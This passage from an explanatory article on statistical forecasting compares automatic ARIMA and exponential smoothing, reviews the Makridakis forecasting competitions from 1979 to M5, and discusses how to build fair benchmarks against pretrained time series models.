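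- **Seasonal differences:** the 2008 algorithm used the Canova–Hansen test, and forecast replaced it with the seasonal strength rule in 2018. The Python toolkit aeon, whose AutoARIMA relies on the package pmdarima, describes its method as based on the R function but still uses Canova–Hansen. The two programs can therefore disagree about whether to difference the same series.
- **Comparing differences:** unlike most packages, Svetunkov's smooth can use AICc to compare models with different numbers of differences, as explained earlier.
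- **Starting states:** the exponential smoothing function in smooth can estimate them or find them by running the model backwards through the data, according to the R Project's *Exponential Smoothing in SSOE state space model*.

Results can also change between versions of one package. For annual US electricity generation from 1949 to 2003, Hyndman and Khandakar's program originally chose ETS(M,Md,N). The current default excludes multiplicative trends and chooses ETS(M,A,N). The forecasts for 2013 are close, at 4,410 and 4,371 billion kilowatt-hours, but the new version's 95% interval (3,012 to 5,730) is twice as wide as the original's (3,759 to 5,096).

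Some changes corrected errors. *forecast (development version)*, the package's changelog, records that until December 2014 trend damping began at the second step, a delay that Gardner criticised. In July 2012, a faulty release made auto.arima return ARIMA(0,0,0) about half the time, and the developers replaced it five days later. A benchmark run with that release would have forecast the mean for many series that needed a more complex model.

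### Running time

Hyndman and Khandakar reported in 2008 that each of their four example ETS forecasts took at most a few seconds on a standard PC. The electricity series took the longest because its prediction intervals required 5,000 simulated paths. According to the changelog, ets became much faster in 2013, when the developers moved its optimisation into compiled code.

The time an ARIMA search takes depends mainly on the number of models. With the default limits, a full search for a monthly series covers 96 combinations of orders, or 192 models if each can have a constant. The documentation warns that a full search can be very slow and recommends it only to users with a single series and time to spare.

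The R program has another shortcut for series with more than 150 observations or a seasonal period above 12. During the search, it estimates each model by the conditional sum of squares and calculates an approximate AICc. It then refits the model with the lowest score by maximum likelihood. If the refitted model fails the root check, the program tries the next best one. This saves time on long series, but the approximate scores can rank the models differently from the exact ones.

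At one second per series, the 100,000 series of M4 would take 28 hours on one processor core. Each series is a separate calculation, so 16 cores would reduce this to less than two hours. Rolling-origin evaluation takes longer, because re-selecting the model at ten origins requires ten full searches per series.

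## What the forecasting competitions found

Since 1979, Spyros Makridakis and various colleagues have run many forecasting methods on the same series and compared their errors. These studies provide most of the evidence on how ARIMA and exponential smoothing perform on real data.

| Study | Results published | Series | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makridakis and Hibon | 1979 | 111 | Yearly, quarterly and monthly |
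| M-Competition | 1982 | 1,001 | Yearly, quarterly and monthly |
| M2 | 1993 | 29 | Mostly from companies, forecast in real time |
| M3 | 2000 | 3,003 | Mainly yearly, quarterly and monthly |
| M4 | 2020 | 100,000 | Yearly to hourly |
| M5 | 2020 | 42,840 | Daily sales at Walmart |

In the early studies, ARIMA models chosen by the Box–Jenkins procedure usually had larger average errors than simple exponential smoothing. This was puzzling, because simple smoothing is itself an ARIMA model.

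### The 1979 study and the dispute it caused

*Accuracy of Forecasting* (Makridakis and Hibon, 1979) compared methods on 111 series. It measured accuracy by the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which expresses each error as a percentage of the actual value. Simple smoothing of seasonally adjusted data had a lower MAPE than Box–Jenkins models overall and at most horizons. Even Naive2, the seasonally adjusted naive forecast, did a little better than Box–Jenkins.

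Several statisticians at the meeting did not believe the result. Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* quotes from the published discussion. Maurice Priestley argued that a method's performance depends on which model the series obeys and on how well the analyst identifies it. The researchers replied that "empirical evidence is in disagreement with his theoretical arguments". Chris Chatfield found it hard to believe that Box–Jenkins, "if properly applied", could be worse than so many simple methods, and suspected that the two researchers lacked the skill to use it. W. G. Gilchrist wondered whether they had started the models with poor initial errors.

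Chatfield had a point that the study's design could not separate a weak method from a weak analyst, because the same researchers had run every method. Priestley's argument is harder to defend because it assumes that a real series follows some fixed model and that an analyst can find this model from a few dozen observations.

### The M-Competition

Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, responded to the charge of incompetence by having experts run the methods they knew. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) treat this as the first forecasting competition because they count only contests in which participants submit their own forecasts.

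The 1,001 series came from firms, industries and national statistics. Of these, 181 were yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. The organisers held back the last 6 observations of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series, and compared 24 methods on them. The expert needed more than an hour to fit a Box–Jenkins model to each series. Modelling all 1,001 would have taken about six months of full-time work, so the expert modelled every ninth series, 111 in all.

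Simple smoothing again had a lower MAPE than Box–Jenkins overall and at most horizons. The organisers also ranked the 24 methods on each series and averaged the ranks. The average ranks of Box–Jenkins and simple smoothing of seasonally adjusted data differed by 0.09, less than the 0.36 needed for significance at the 1% level. Box–Jenkins ranked 1.13 places higher on yearly data, 0.39 higher on quarterly data and 0.06 lower on monthly data, but none of these differences was significant either.

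The ranks in the M-Competition suggest that Box–Jenkins was about as accurate as simple smoothing on a typical series, and that larger errors on some series raised its MAPE. Saying that ARIMA lost therefore overstates the result. Still, an hour of expert work per series produced no clear improvement over a method that a computer could apply unaided.

The organisers suspected that some of the sophisticated methods extrapolated too much trend. Everette Gardner agreed in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, a set of responses edited by Armstrong and Lusk (1983). He observed that methods with a linear trend tended to overshoot at long horizons, and he saw no important advantage for Box–Jenkins anywhere in the results. The best long-range forecasts came from a method by Rudolf Lewandowski, which usually shrank the trend as the horizon grew.

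### M2 and M3

M2 had only 29 series, 23 of them from companies, according to *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*. Participants forecast in real time and could use judgement as well as the data. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) report that simple methods were again more accurate than ARIMA. But M2 had too few series to add much to the evidence from the two earlier studies.

M3 had three times as many series as the M-Competition, and its ARIMA forecasts came from automatic programs. The table gives results for three of the original entries and for the R programs AutoETS and AutoARIMA, which forecast the same series years later. The sMAPE figures are recalculated and slightly lower than those published in 2000.

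| Method | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 12.76% | 1.39 |
| Forecast Pro | 13.06% | 1.47 |
| Forecast Pro, ARIMA models only | 13.72% | 1.54 |
| AutoETS (later) | 13.07% | 1.43 |
| AutoARIMA (later) | 13.57% | 1.45 |
| Average of AutoETS and AutoARIMA (later) | 12.77% | 1.40 |

Forecast Pro is a commercial program that chooses between exponential smoothing and ARIMA for each series. Restricting it to ARIMA raised its sMAPE by 5%. The comparison is cleaner than most because both sets of forecasts came from the same software.

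Theta, the most accurate method in M3, came with a complicated description. According to Hyndman, it later turned out to be much simpler than it looked. The method works as follows:

1. Remove any seasonal pattern and fit a straight line to the series.
2. Double each observation's distance from the line, which gives a second series with larger fluctuations.
3. Forecast the second series by simple exponential smoothing, which produces a flat forecast.
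4. Average the flat forecast with the extended line, and restore the seasonal pattern.

For the six values 100, 104, 103, 108, 110 and 109, the fitted line rises by 1.94 a step and reaches 112.5 at the seventh value. Smoothing the second series with α = 0.5, starting from its first value, gives 108.0. Theta's forecast is the average of the two, 110.2, and its next two forecasts are 111.2 and 112.2.

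These forecasts rise by 0.97 a step, exactly half the slope of the line. Apart from the effect of the starting values, Theta is simple smoothing with a drift added, which makes it an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with a constant. An ordinary ARIMA program would set the constant to the value that best fits the past, whereas Theta always uses half the fitted slope. Theta, the most successful method in M3, therefore extrapolates less growth than a fitted ARIMA model normally would.

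### M4

By 2015, the case for simple methods seemed settled to many forecasters. In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 32 papers and found none in which the balance of evidence favoured complexity. In the 25 papers with numerical comparisons, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average than simple ones. Neural networks had done no better in competitions. In a 2006 contest on 111 of the monthly M3 series, none of the more than 60 algorithms submitted beat the original M3 entries.

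M4 had 100,000 series, of which 95,000 were yearly, quarterly or monthly. *The M4 Competition* (2020) compares 61 methods, including benchmarks that the organisers ran themselves. The ranking uses OWA, on which Naive2 scores exactly 1:

| Method | OWA |
|---|---|
| Winner: exponential smoothing with a neural network | 0.821 |
| Theta | 0.897 |
| Average of simple, Holt and damped-trend smoothing | 0.898 |
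| ARIMA, chosen automatically | 0.903 |
| Damped-trend smoothing | 0.907 |
| ETS, chosen automatically | 0.908 |
| Holt's method | 0.971 |
| Simple smoothing | 0.975 |
| Naive2 | 1.000 |

ARIMA scored slightly better than ETS this time, but the difference of 0.005 has no practical importance. Theta, ARIMA, ETS, the damped trend and the average of three smoothing methods all scored within about 1% of one another. A new method would therefore look about equally good against any of these benchmarks, but considerably better against Holt's method or simple smoothing.

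The winner's OWA was 8.6% lower than that of the three-method average, ending a long run of results in which complex methods had not been more accurate than simple ones. However, none of the six pure machine learning entries beat the three-method average, and only one beat Naive2.

### How the M4 winner used exponential smoothing

The winning method, by Slawek Smyl, then an engineer at Uber, keeps two of the Holt–Winters equations and replaces the third. For a seasonal series, it updates the level and the seasonal factors in nearly the usual way:

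$$\ell_t=\alpha\frac{y_t}{s_t}+(1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1}$$

$$s_{t+m}=\gamma\frac{y_t}{\ell_t}+(1-\gamma)s_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the seasonal factor for time t, which the method estimated one cycle earlier. There is no slope equation. A neural network supplies a growth factor $g_h$ for each horizon instead:

$$\hat y_{t+h}=\ell_t\,g_h\,s_{t+h}$$

In the earlier Holt–Winters example, a level of 110, a slope of 2 and a seasonal factor of 1.1 gave a forecast of 123.2. If the network's growth factor is 1.02, Smyl's method forecasts 110 × 1.02 × 1.1 = 123.4. The two can differ much more at longer horizons, because Holt–Winters extends the trend in a straight line, while the network's trend can curve.

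The network's inputs are recent values of the series, divided by the level and the seasonal factors. This puts a company with sales of 50 and a country with exports of 50 billion on the same scale, so one network can learn from both. Each series has its own α, γ and starting seasonal factors, while all the series in a group, such as the monthly ones, share the network's weights. Training adjusts the series' own parameters and the shared weights together to reduce the forecast errors.

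A single series of 60 or 100 observations is far too short to train a neural network, which probably explains why earlier entries did poorly. M4 had 48,000 monthly series. Smyl's network could learn from all of them how growth tends to continue or fade, while exponential smoothing handled the level and seasonality of each one. Smyl also averaged the forecasts of several networks.

### M5

*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest to forecast 28 days of unit sales for 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores. Many of these products sell nothing on most days. Participants also received prices, promotions and a calendar of special events, and had to forecast sales at 12 levels, from a single product in one store up to all sales together.

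To score entries, the organisers divided each series' mean squared error by that of the naive method on the training data and took the square root. They gave more weight to products with higher revenue and averaged the results over the 12 levels, so lower scores are better.

In the table, "bottom-up" means forecasting sales of each product in each store and adding up the forecasts. "Top-down" means forecasting total sales and dividing the forecast among the products in proportion to their recent shares.

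| Method | Average of 12 levels | Total sales | One product in one store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 0.520 | 0.199 | 0.884 |
| ETS, bottom-up | 0.671 | 0.426 | 0.915 |
| ETS, top-down | 0.720 | 0.470 | 0.915 |
| ARIMA, top-down | 0.796 | 0.615 | 0.910 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.847 | 0.560 | 1.176 |
| ARIMA, bottom-up | 0.908 | 0.829 | 0.917 |
| Simple smoothing, bottom-up | 0.969 | 0.921 | 0.932 |

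Only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, beat bottom-up ETS, the best of the 24 benchmarks. The winner, which averaged many models built from decision trees, beat it by 22.4%. Another 257 teams had submitted a forecast that would have beaten the benchmark but chose a worse one as their final entry.

Bottom-up ARIMA did much worse than ETS overall, yet the two were almost equally accurate for single products. This is probably because the ARIMA program left the weekly sales pattern out of many of its models, since ARIMA's score for total sales is close to that of simple smoothing, which has no weekly pattern.

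A small omission of this kind matters much more when forecasting the total for many products. Suppose a model misses a weekly swing one tenth the size of a product's random variation. For one product, this raises the root mean squared error by 0.5%. If 100 products share the same swing and their random variation is independent, the missed swings add up in full while the random variation largely cancels out. The error in the total is 41% larger than if the model had included the swing.

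The winner beat bottom-up ETS by 22.4%, but the teams had data on prices and events, while bottom-up ETS used only past sales. When the organisers added two calendar variables to their top-down benchmarks, the score improved by 6% for ETS and 13% for ARIMA. The 50 best teams beat the benchmark by an average of 40% for total sales but by only about 3% at the three most detailed levels.

Kolassa notes in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (2021) that the winner was more accurate than bottom-up ETS on just 58.5% of the series, and that ETS beat all of the top five teams on 19.3%. Kolassa also doubts that Walmart is typical. It keeps its prices low all year and relies little on promotions, which makes its sales easier to forecast with exponential smoothing. A method that ignores promotions should do worse at a shop that runs them often.

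The 7.5% figure may also make ETS look harder to beat than it is, because some teams probably lost interest after a first attempt. Kolassa argues that the figure still shows that connecting standard machine learning tools is not enough to beat a simple benchmark.

### The 1997 experiment on the Box–Jenkins steps

Long before M4, Makridakis and Hibon had tried to find out which part of the Box–Jenkins procedure caused its poor results. Their 1997 experiment used an automatic version of the procedure in Forecast Pro. On the 111 series that the expert had modelled for the M-Competition, the program was about as accurate as the expert, so the researchers could use all 1,001 series and change one step at a time. The result also counted against Gwilym Jenkins's 1974 statement to the Royal Statistical Society that model building was "best done by the human brain".

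| Change to the procedure | Effect on MAPE |
|---|---|
| Adjust for seasonality before fitting | Slightly lower at all horizons, but not statistically significant |
| Take logarithms or a power where necessary | Slightly lower, especially at long horizons; significant only at 18 steps |
| Subtract a fitted line instead of differencing | Slightly higher at short horizons, slightly lower at long ones |
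| Use a damped trend instead of differencing | Consistently lower, for all four kinds of damping |
| Always use AR(1), AR(2) or ARMA(1,1) on the adjusted data | As low as with the chosen model, or lower |

The four kinds of damping were:

- the damped trend of Gardner and McKenzie;
- a flat extrapolation from simple smoothing;
- a fitted line whose rise shrinks at each step by an estimated autoregressive coefficient;
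- the latest difference, shrunk in the same way.

In each case, the researchers removed the trend, fitted an ARMA model to what was left and added the extrapolated trend back.

Damping the trend made the clearest difference. An ARMA model that used the same trend as a successful smoothing method was slightly more accurate than that method. Makridakis and Hibon concluded that the ARMA part of the procedure was sound and that the main problem was differencing, which Box and Jenkins use to make the mean stationary.

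The last row of the table is almost as strong evidence against the original procedure. Fitting an AR(1) model to every series required no study of autocorrelations or residuals, and it forecast at least as well as the chosen models. Pure moving average models were less successful, forecasting worse than the chosen models at short horizons but better at long ones.

### Was differencing really the problem?

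ARIMA's forecast errors are hard to attribute to differencing itself. Simple exponential smoothing and Gardner and McKenzie's damped trend are both equivalent to ARIMA models that difference the data once, so an ARIMA program can difference the data and still produce a flat or damped forecast.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the models chosen by the program projected too much past growth into the future. A model can do this if it includes a constant after differencing the data once, or if it differences the data twice. Counting how many of the 1,001 chosen models had either feature would help test this conclusion.

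MAPE may also have exaggerated the benefit of damping. With positive data, a forecast that is too low can never be wrong by more than 100%, but one that is too high has no such limit. Suppose a future value is equally likely to be 50 or 150:

| Forecast | Error if the value is 50 | Error if the value is 150 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 75 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 0% | 67% | 33% |

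MAPE can favour a forecast of 50 even when the mean outcome is 100. Damping lowers the forecasts of a rising series, so it could reduce MAPE even if growth did not slow down. In 1983, Gardner warned that the percentage errors in the M-Competition were badly skewed, and he preferred their median.

The damped version of the fitted line adds to this doubt. As printed, its formula shrinks the whole rise since the start of the series as well as future growth. For the six values and a coefficient of 0.8, the trend would be 109.7 one step ahead and 102.2 ten steps ahead, falling back toward 98.9. If the researchers' program used this formula, it is surprising that the forecasts beat differencing, unless the coefficients were usually close to 1 or MAPE favored low forecasts.

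The experiment also used only one program and one set of data, and the data were not new. Gardner and McKenzie had already shown in 1985 that damping worked well on series from the M-Competition. M3 and M4 provide better support for damping because their results come from other series and do not rely on MAPE. Theta won M3 with half the fitted slope, and in M4 the damped trend scored 0.907 and Holt's method 0.971.

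The later results for ARIMA count against the idea that differencing was the main problem. On the M3 series, Forecast Pro's ARIMA models had a 5.0% higher sMAPE and a 7.7% higher MASE than AutoETS. For AutoARIMA, the gaps were 3.8% and 1.4%. On M4, ARIMA was slightly more accurate than ETS. Modern automatic ARIMA has closed most of the gap on M3, at least by MASE, and all of it on M4, even though it still differences the data. It does restrict trends, for example by excluding a constant when it differences the data twice.

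Caution is warranted because the M3 test data were public long before AutoARIMA was used to forecast them, and its developers used M3 and M4 series to set the threshold for seasonal differencing. Neither is likely to explain the whole improvement. M5 is a more serious exception, since bottom-up ARIMA's error was 35% higher than ETS's. But the probable cause was a missing weekly pattern, which has little to do with extrapolating too much trend.

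### Why combinations did well

In the M-Competition, a simple average of six methods had a lower MAPE and a better average rank than any of the six. In M3, the average of AutoETS and AutoARIMA would have been about as accurate as Theta. In M4, simple smoothing scored 0.975, Holt's method 0.971 and the damped trend method 0.907, but the average of their forecasts scored 0.898. One entry took the median of four automatic forecasts, including ETS and ARIMA, and finished sixth with 0.848. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods in M4 were combinations.

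Averaging helps because different methods make partly different errors. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have root mean squared errors of σ and rσ, with r at least 1, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The mean squared error of their average is:

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+r^2+2\rho r)}{4}$$

If the ARIMA and ETS forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average has a root mean squared error 5% lower than either. At the same correlation, the average beats the better forecast only if the worse one's root mean squared error is less than about 11% larger.

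Averaging also reduces the risk of relying on the wrong trend. Simple smoothing gives a flat forecast and Holt's method gives a sloped line, so their average lies between the two. The success of damping and Theta suggests that the best forecast is often in that range.

Newbold and Granger reported in 1974 that combining forecasts improved accuracy. Priestley objected that this could be true only if the Box–Jenkins model was inadequate. His logic is sound, because averaging cannot improve a forecast that already makes the best use of the past. The gains found in practice show that individual models usually are inadequate. Hyndman considers this inevitable, since real data come from processes more complicated than any model.

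The M-Competition included a second combination of the same six methods, with weights based on their past errors, and it did slightly worse than the simple average. The weights are estimates, and on short series, errors in them can reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it. M4's runner-up used far more data to set its weights, training a machine learning model on thousands of series to combine nine standard methods, including ARIMA and ETS. It scored 0.838.

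Combining methods does not always improve accuracy. Gardner pointed out that the six-method average in the M-Competition did not have the lowest mean squared error, because two of its component methods, both without a trend, made large errors. In M5, the average of bottom-up ETS and ARIMA scored 0.723, worse than the 0.671 of ETS alone, which contradicts the statement by Makridakis and colleagues that combinations did at least as well as the methods in them. For single products, where the two methods were about equally accurate, the average scored 0.907 and beat both.

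## What makes a fair ARIMA or ETS benchmark

An error figure alone does not show whether a method is good or the series were easy to forecast, and a comparison with benchmarks depends heavily on which benchmarks the researcher chooses. In the M4 competition, a method with an OWA of 0.88 would have been 12% better than the seasonally adjusted naive forecast and 3% better than automatic ETS, but 4% worse than the sixth-placed entry, the median of four automatic forecasts.

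### Why researchers use these two families

AutoARIMA and AutoETS are free, run automatically and produce prediction intervals as well as point forecasts. The competitions since 1979 also give a good idea of how accurate they are likely to be.

Each ARIMA or ETS model also learns only from past values of the series it forecasts, so its training data cannot include the test data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) examines the risk that pretrained models were trained on the test data.

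The naive or seasonal naive forecast is the minimum benchmark, and a method that cannot beat it is of no practical use on that data. ARIMA and ETS represent competent standard practice, roughly what a firm could have today at almost no cost. A combination of automatic forecasts is the strongest simple benchmark. A method presented as an advance over statistical forecasting needs to beat this combination, because anyone who can run ARIMA and ETS can also average their forecasts.

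### Scores relative to a baseline

Benchmarks with many data sets usually report errors relative to a baseline. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, describe a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks that works as follows:

1. For each task, average the method's MASE over all series and forecast origins.
2. Divide by the same figure for the seasonal naive forecast. A method with a MASE of 0.9 against 1.2 gets a ratio of 0.75.
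3. Take the geometric mean of the ratios, which is the R-th root of their product for R tasks.
4. Subtract the result from 1 to get the skill score.

$$S=1-\left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_r}{E_r^{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/R}$$

A skill score of 0 means that the method is as accurate as the baseline on average, and 1 means perfect forecasts. The choice of a geometric mean can decide which method comes first. Suppose two methods have these error ratios on three data sets:

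| | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Method B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 20% |

B has the lower arithmetic mean, but A has the lower geometric mean. Another problem with the arithmetic mean is that its ranking depends on the baseline. If we divide A's errors by B's, the ratios average 1.13, so A looks worse. If we divide B's errors by A's, they average 1.22, so B looks worse. The geometric mean puts A ahead by 6% either way, because a ratio of 2 and a ratio of ½ cancel out.

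A's error on the third data set is 70% above the baseline's, so a firm that cannot tolerate such failures would still prefer B. A geometric mean is also sensitive to ratios close to zero. Shchur and colleagues therefore limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, but with 100 tasks, a single ratio of 0.01 instead of 1 still lowers the mean by 4.5%.

Skill scores from different benchmarks are comparable only if the baseline and the data are the same. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses the plain naive forecast as its baseline, which is much easier to beat on seasonal data than the seasonal naive forecast in fev-bench. Within one benchmark, we can convert a score to another baseline. In fev-bench, for example, a combination of statistical methods has a skill score of 16.4%, so a method that scores 20% has an error only 4% lower than the combination's (0.80 / 0.836 = 0.96).

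Many benchmarks also report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a method has the lower error. In the example, A beats B on two data sets out of three. A win rate doesn't measure the size of the differences, and a method's average win rate changes whenever someone adds another method to the benchmark.

An average over varied data can hide what a particular user needs to know. A forecasting method can have the best average score on a benchmark without being the best choice for monthly sales or any other single kind of series. *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented contest in running, cricket, soccer and chess, in which one of the researchers, given consistently high scores in all four, finishes ahead of Usain Bolt and Magnus Carlsen.

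### Settings that weaken ARIMA and ETS

Results reported for "ARIMA" in two papers can come from quite different setups. The settings below come from fev-bench and *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off* (Jerome and Simon, 2026), which studies how much data classical methods need to match pretrained models. Both papers document their choices better than average.

| Setting for ARIMA and ETS | fev-bench | Jerome and Simon |
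|---|---|---|
| Longest seasonal period | 200 | 24 |
| Observations used for fitting | Last 1,000 at most | Last 200 at most |
| If a model cannot be fitted | Seasonal naive score | Result omitted |

**Seasonal period.** Data recorded every 15 minutes have a daily cycle of 96 observations. With a limit of 24, the program fits a six-hour cycle instead. If the true pattern is a smooth daily wave, the four values at the same point in the six-hour cycle average to zero, so the program finds no seasonality. The limit of 200 in fev-bench is less restrictive, but 13 of the 100 tasks use data recorded every minute or every five minutes, with daily cycles of 1,440 or 288 observations.

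Hewamalage and colleagues report that papers at leading AI conferences, including some that won best paper awards, have used non-seasonal models as benchmarks for long-range forecasts of seasonal series.

Limiting the history given to ARIMA and ETS models keeps running times manageable. In hourly data, 1,000 observations cover six weeks and 200 cover eight days, so neither is enough to learn a yearly pattern. Several pretrained models in fev-bench could use 4,000 observations or more, and one could use 16,000. Shortening the history matters less for series without long cycles, because exponential smoothing gives almost no weight to the distant past.

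Forecasters usually refit ARIMA and ETS at every forecast origin. Jerome and Simon instead fit each model once, on the first 60% of the series, and test it on the last 20%. Its forecasts use the newer observations, but its parameters stay the same. Suppose simple exponential smoothing suits a series, and the best α rises from 0.2 to 0.5 after the fit. Keeping α at 0.2 then makes the one-step-ahead root mean squared error 12% higher than it would be with α at 0.5. Hewamalage and colleagues note that refitting is often impractical for data recorded every few minutes, so fitting once is sometimes a reasonable compromise.

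**Failed fits.** fev-bench gives a model the seasonal naive score on any task where it crashes or runs out of time. The statistical combination failed on 4 of the 100 tasks. This hardly affected its skill score, which would have been 17.0% instead of 16.4% if it had done as well on those tasks as on the others. Frequent failures would matter more. A method that reduces errors by 20% when it runs but fails on 30 of 100 tasks would score only 14.5%, and readers could not tell why unless the paper reported the failures, as fev-bench does.

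ARIMA programs usually don't take logarithms of the data unless the user asks. This puts ARIMA at a disadvantage on series whose fluctuations grow with the level, which ETS can handle with multiplicative errors and seasonality. But log-transforming every series can produce worse forecasts than leaving them all untransformed.

### How preprocessing changes the ranking

Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models*, measured the effect of transformations on 11 methods. They used 29,000 series from M4, of which 24,000 were quarterly and the rest weekly, daily or hourly. Before forecasting, they applied all 16 on/off combinations of four steps: a Box–Cox transformation, a first difference, a seasonal difference, and rescaling to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This required about 5.1 million forecasting runs. After each run,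 they reversed the steps and calculated the MASE on the original scale.

The table shows the average MASE for six of the methods. The last column gives the lowest average when the same combination is applied to all the series. XGBoost is based on decision trees, and the multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network. Chronos-2 is a pretrained model, and this version was trained only on artificial series.

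| Method | No steps | Box–Cox only | First difference only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2.35 | 3.18 | 2.23 | 2.20 |
| ETS | 2.25 | 2.38 | 2.40 | 2.18 |
| Linear regression | 2.87 | 3.75 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| XGBoost | 2.75 | 2.61 | 2.34 | 2.16 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 31.88 | 4.27 | 3.10 | 2.21 |
| Chronos-2 (artificial data) | 2.29 | 2.56 | 2.09 | 2.09 |

Applying Box–Cox to every series raised ARIMA's error by 35% and ETS's by 6%, probably because reversing a logarithm turns a moderate error into a large one. A forecast 0.7 too high in logarithms is twice the correct value on the original scale. Such errors can raise the average a great deal even if they occur on a minority of series. When Makridakis and Hibon took logarithms or powers only where necessary, accuracy improved slightly, so forecasters should make the choice series by series.

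A comparison can also be unfair to the neural network. ARIMA differences the data itself and ETS tracks the level, so both can handle raw data. A perceptron cannot, and on raw data it scores 14 times worse than ETS. With the best combination of preprocessing steps for each method, the two score almost the same, at 2.21 and 2.18. When ETS, or a new method that rescales its own input, beats a neural network trained on raw data, the difference may be due almost entirely to preprocessing.

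Galindo Padilha and colleagues also pick the best of the 16 preprocessing combinations for each series, which lowers the errors by 27% to 87%, depending on the method. ETS has the best average rank of the 11 methods without preprocessing (4.61) but falls to ninth with the best combination for each series (6.70). The perceptron rises from tenth (7.34) to first (4.88).

This second ranking is much weaker evidence about forecasting, because the choice relies on the test errors, which no forecaster has in advance. It also favours erratic methods. If a method's 16 forecasts differ widely, one of them is likely to land near the true value by luck, while a stable method makes much the same forecast 16 times. The researchers kept the neural networks' settings fixed and warn against reading the ranks as an optimised leaderboard. The results for a single combination applied to all series are sounder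 evidence, though those averages were also compared on the test data.

### Missing combinations and the dispute over recent papers

Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, argues that many papers on pretrained models compare them with weak statistical benchmarks. Hyndman cites Bergmeir (2024), *LLMs and Foundational Models*, as finding that the statistical methods in these papers were often poorly implemented, missing or selectively chosen. The papers also tended to leave out the combinations that had made statistical methods strong in earlier studies. Hyndman advises asking which benchmarks a paper used, how they were tuned and whether they were allowed to be combined.

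Saqur and colleagues, including Bergmeir, have since proposed a stricter rule, that every deep learning paper on forecasting should include simple and classical baselines that suit the data. They mainly criticize the use of nine data sets, on electricity use, traffic, weather and similar subjects, that have been standard for long-range forecasting since about 2021. Most of these series have strong, regular cycles, which simple methods handle well. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues showed that one-layer linear models beat the leading transformers (the type of neural network behind large language models) on all nine. Saqur and colleagues say that papers in 2025 were still testing large models on these data sets, almost always without a proper classical comparison.

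It is hard to say how common the problem is, because Hyndman names no offending papers and Hewamalage and colleagues chose not to name any. In at least one case, the Autoformer paper left out a naive forecast that would have beaten its model on exchange rates. Researchers also have little incentive to improve a benchmark that their own method has to beat. Green and Armstrong suggested in 2015 that highly ranked journals favour complex methods.

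One early comparison supports the complaint about combinations. Nixtla's *A Statistical Ensemble of traditional methods is 10% more accurate* tested the first version of Chronos, Amazon's pretrained model, on more than 50,000 series from M1 (the M-Competition), M3, M4 and a tourism data set. A combination of AutoARIMA, AutoETS, Theta and another smoothing method had a MASE about 10% better than Chronos's and ran five times as fast. Nixtla develops the software that produced the statistical forecasts, so it had an interest in the result, but it published the code.

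fev-bench, built by a team that includes developers of Chronos, in effect answers the complaint. It includes AutoARIMA, AutoETS and a statistical combination of the same kind, and the newer models clearly beat the combination. Measured by MASE, the combination has a skill score of 16.4%, compared with 26.5% for Chronos-Bolt and 35.5% for Chronos-2, so their errors are 12% and 23% lower. The 12% is the fairer comparison because Chronos-Bolt uses only the series, while Chronos-2 can also use outside information such as prices.

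The two studies disagree partly because they use different models and different data. Almost all of Nixtla's series were yearly, quarterly or monthly, but only 17 of the 100 tasks in fev-bench are. Many of the others have long histories and long cycles, where the limits of 1,000 observations and a period of 200 hold the statistical methods back. Even so, the lack of a combination of statistical methods can no longer explain why pretrained models perform better, at least on fev-bench.

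### Mean and median forecasts

A comparison can also be unfair because the methods are aiming at different targets. Suppose a product sells nothing on 60% of days and 5 units on the other 40%. Its mean daily demand is 2 and its median is 0. The expected errors are:

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 2.00 | 3.16 |
| 2 (the mean) | 2.40 | 2.45 |

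The median forecast has 17% lower absolute error than the other forecast but 29% higher squared error, although both use the same knowledge of demand. The median is zero, so a shop that used it to order stock would never order any.

ARIMA and ETS models with additive errors are normally fitted by something close to least squares, and their point forecasts are means. Many neural networks are trained to minimise absolute error, so they forecast medians. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) therefore favours these networks on skewed data such as retail sales. Hewamalage and colleagues describe researchers who score every method by absolute error but train only their own method to minimise it, while the competing methods minimise squared error.

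When the forecast distribution is symmetric, its mean and median are equal and the problem does not arise. Otherwise, a researcher scoring by MASE can use the median of an ETS model's simulated paths as the forecast. An ARIMA model fitted to logarithms already gives the median if the researcher exponentiates its forecasts without bias adjustment.

Another solution is to score the whole range of outcomes. Quantile loss does this by checking forecasts of several quantiles, such as the value that demand should stay below 90% of the time. For a quantile q, a forecast $\hat y$ and an outcome y, it is:

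$$2\max\{q(y-\hat y),\;(1-q)(\hat y-y)\}$$

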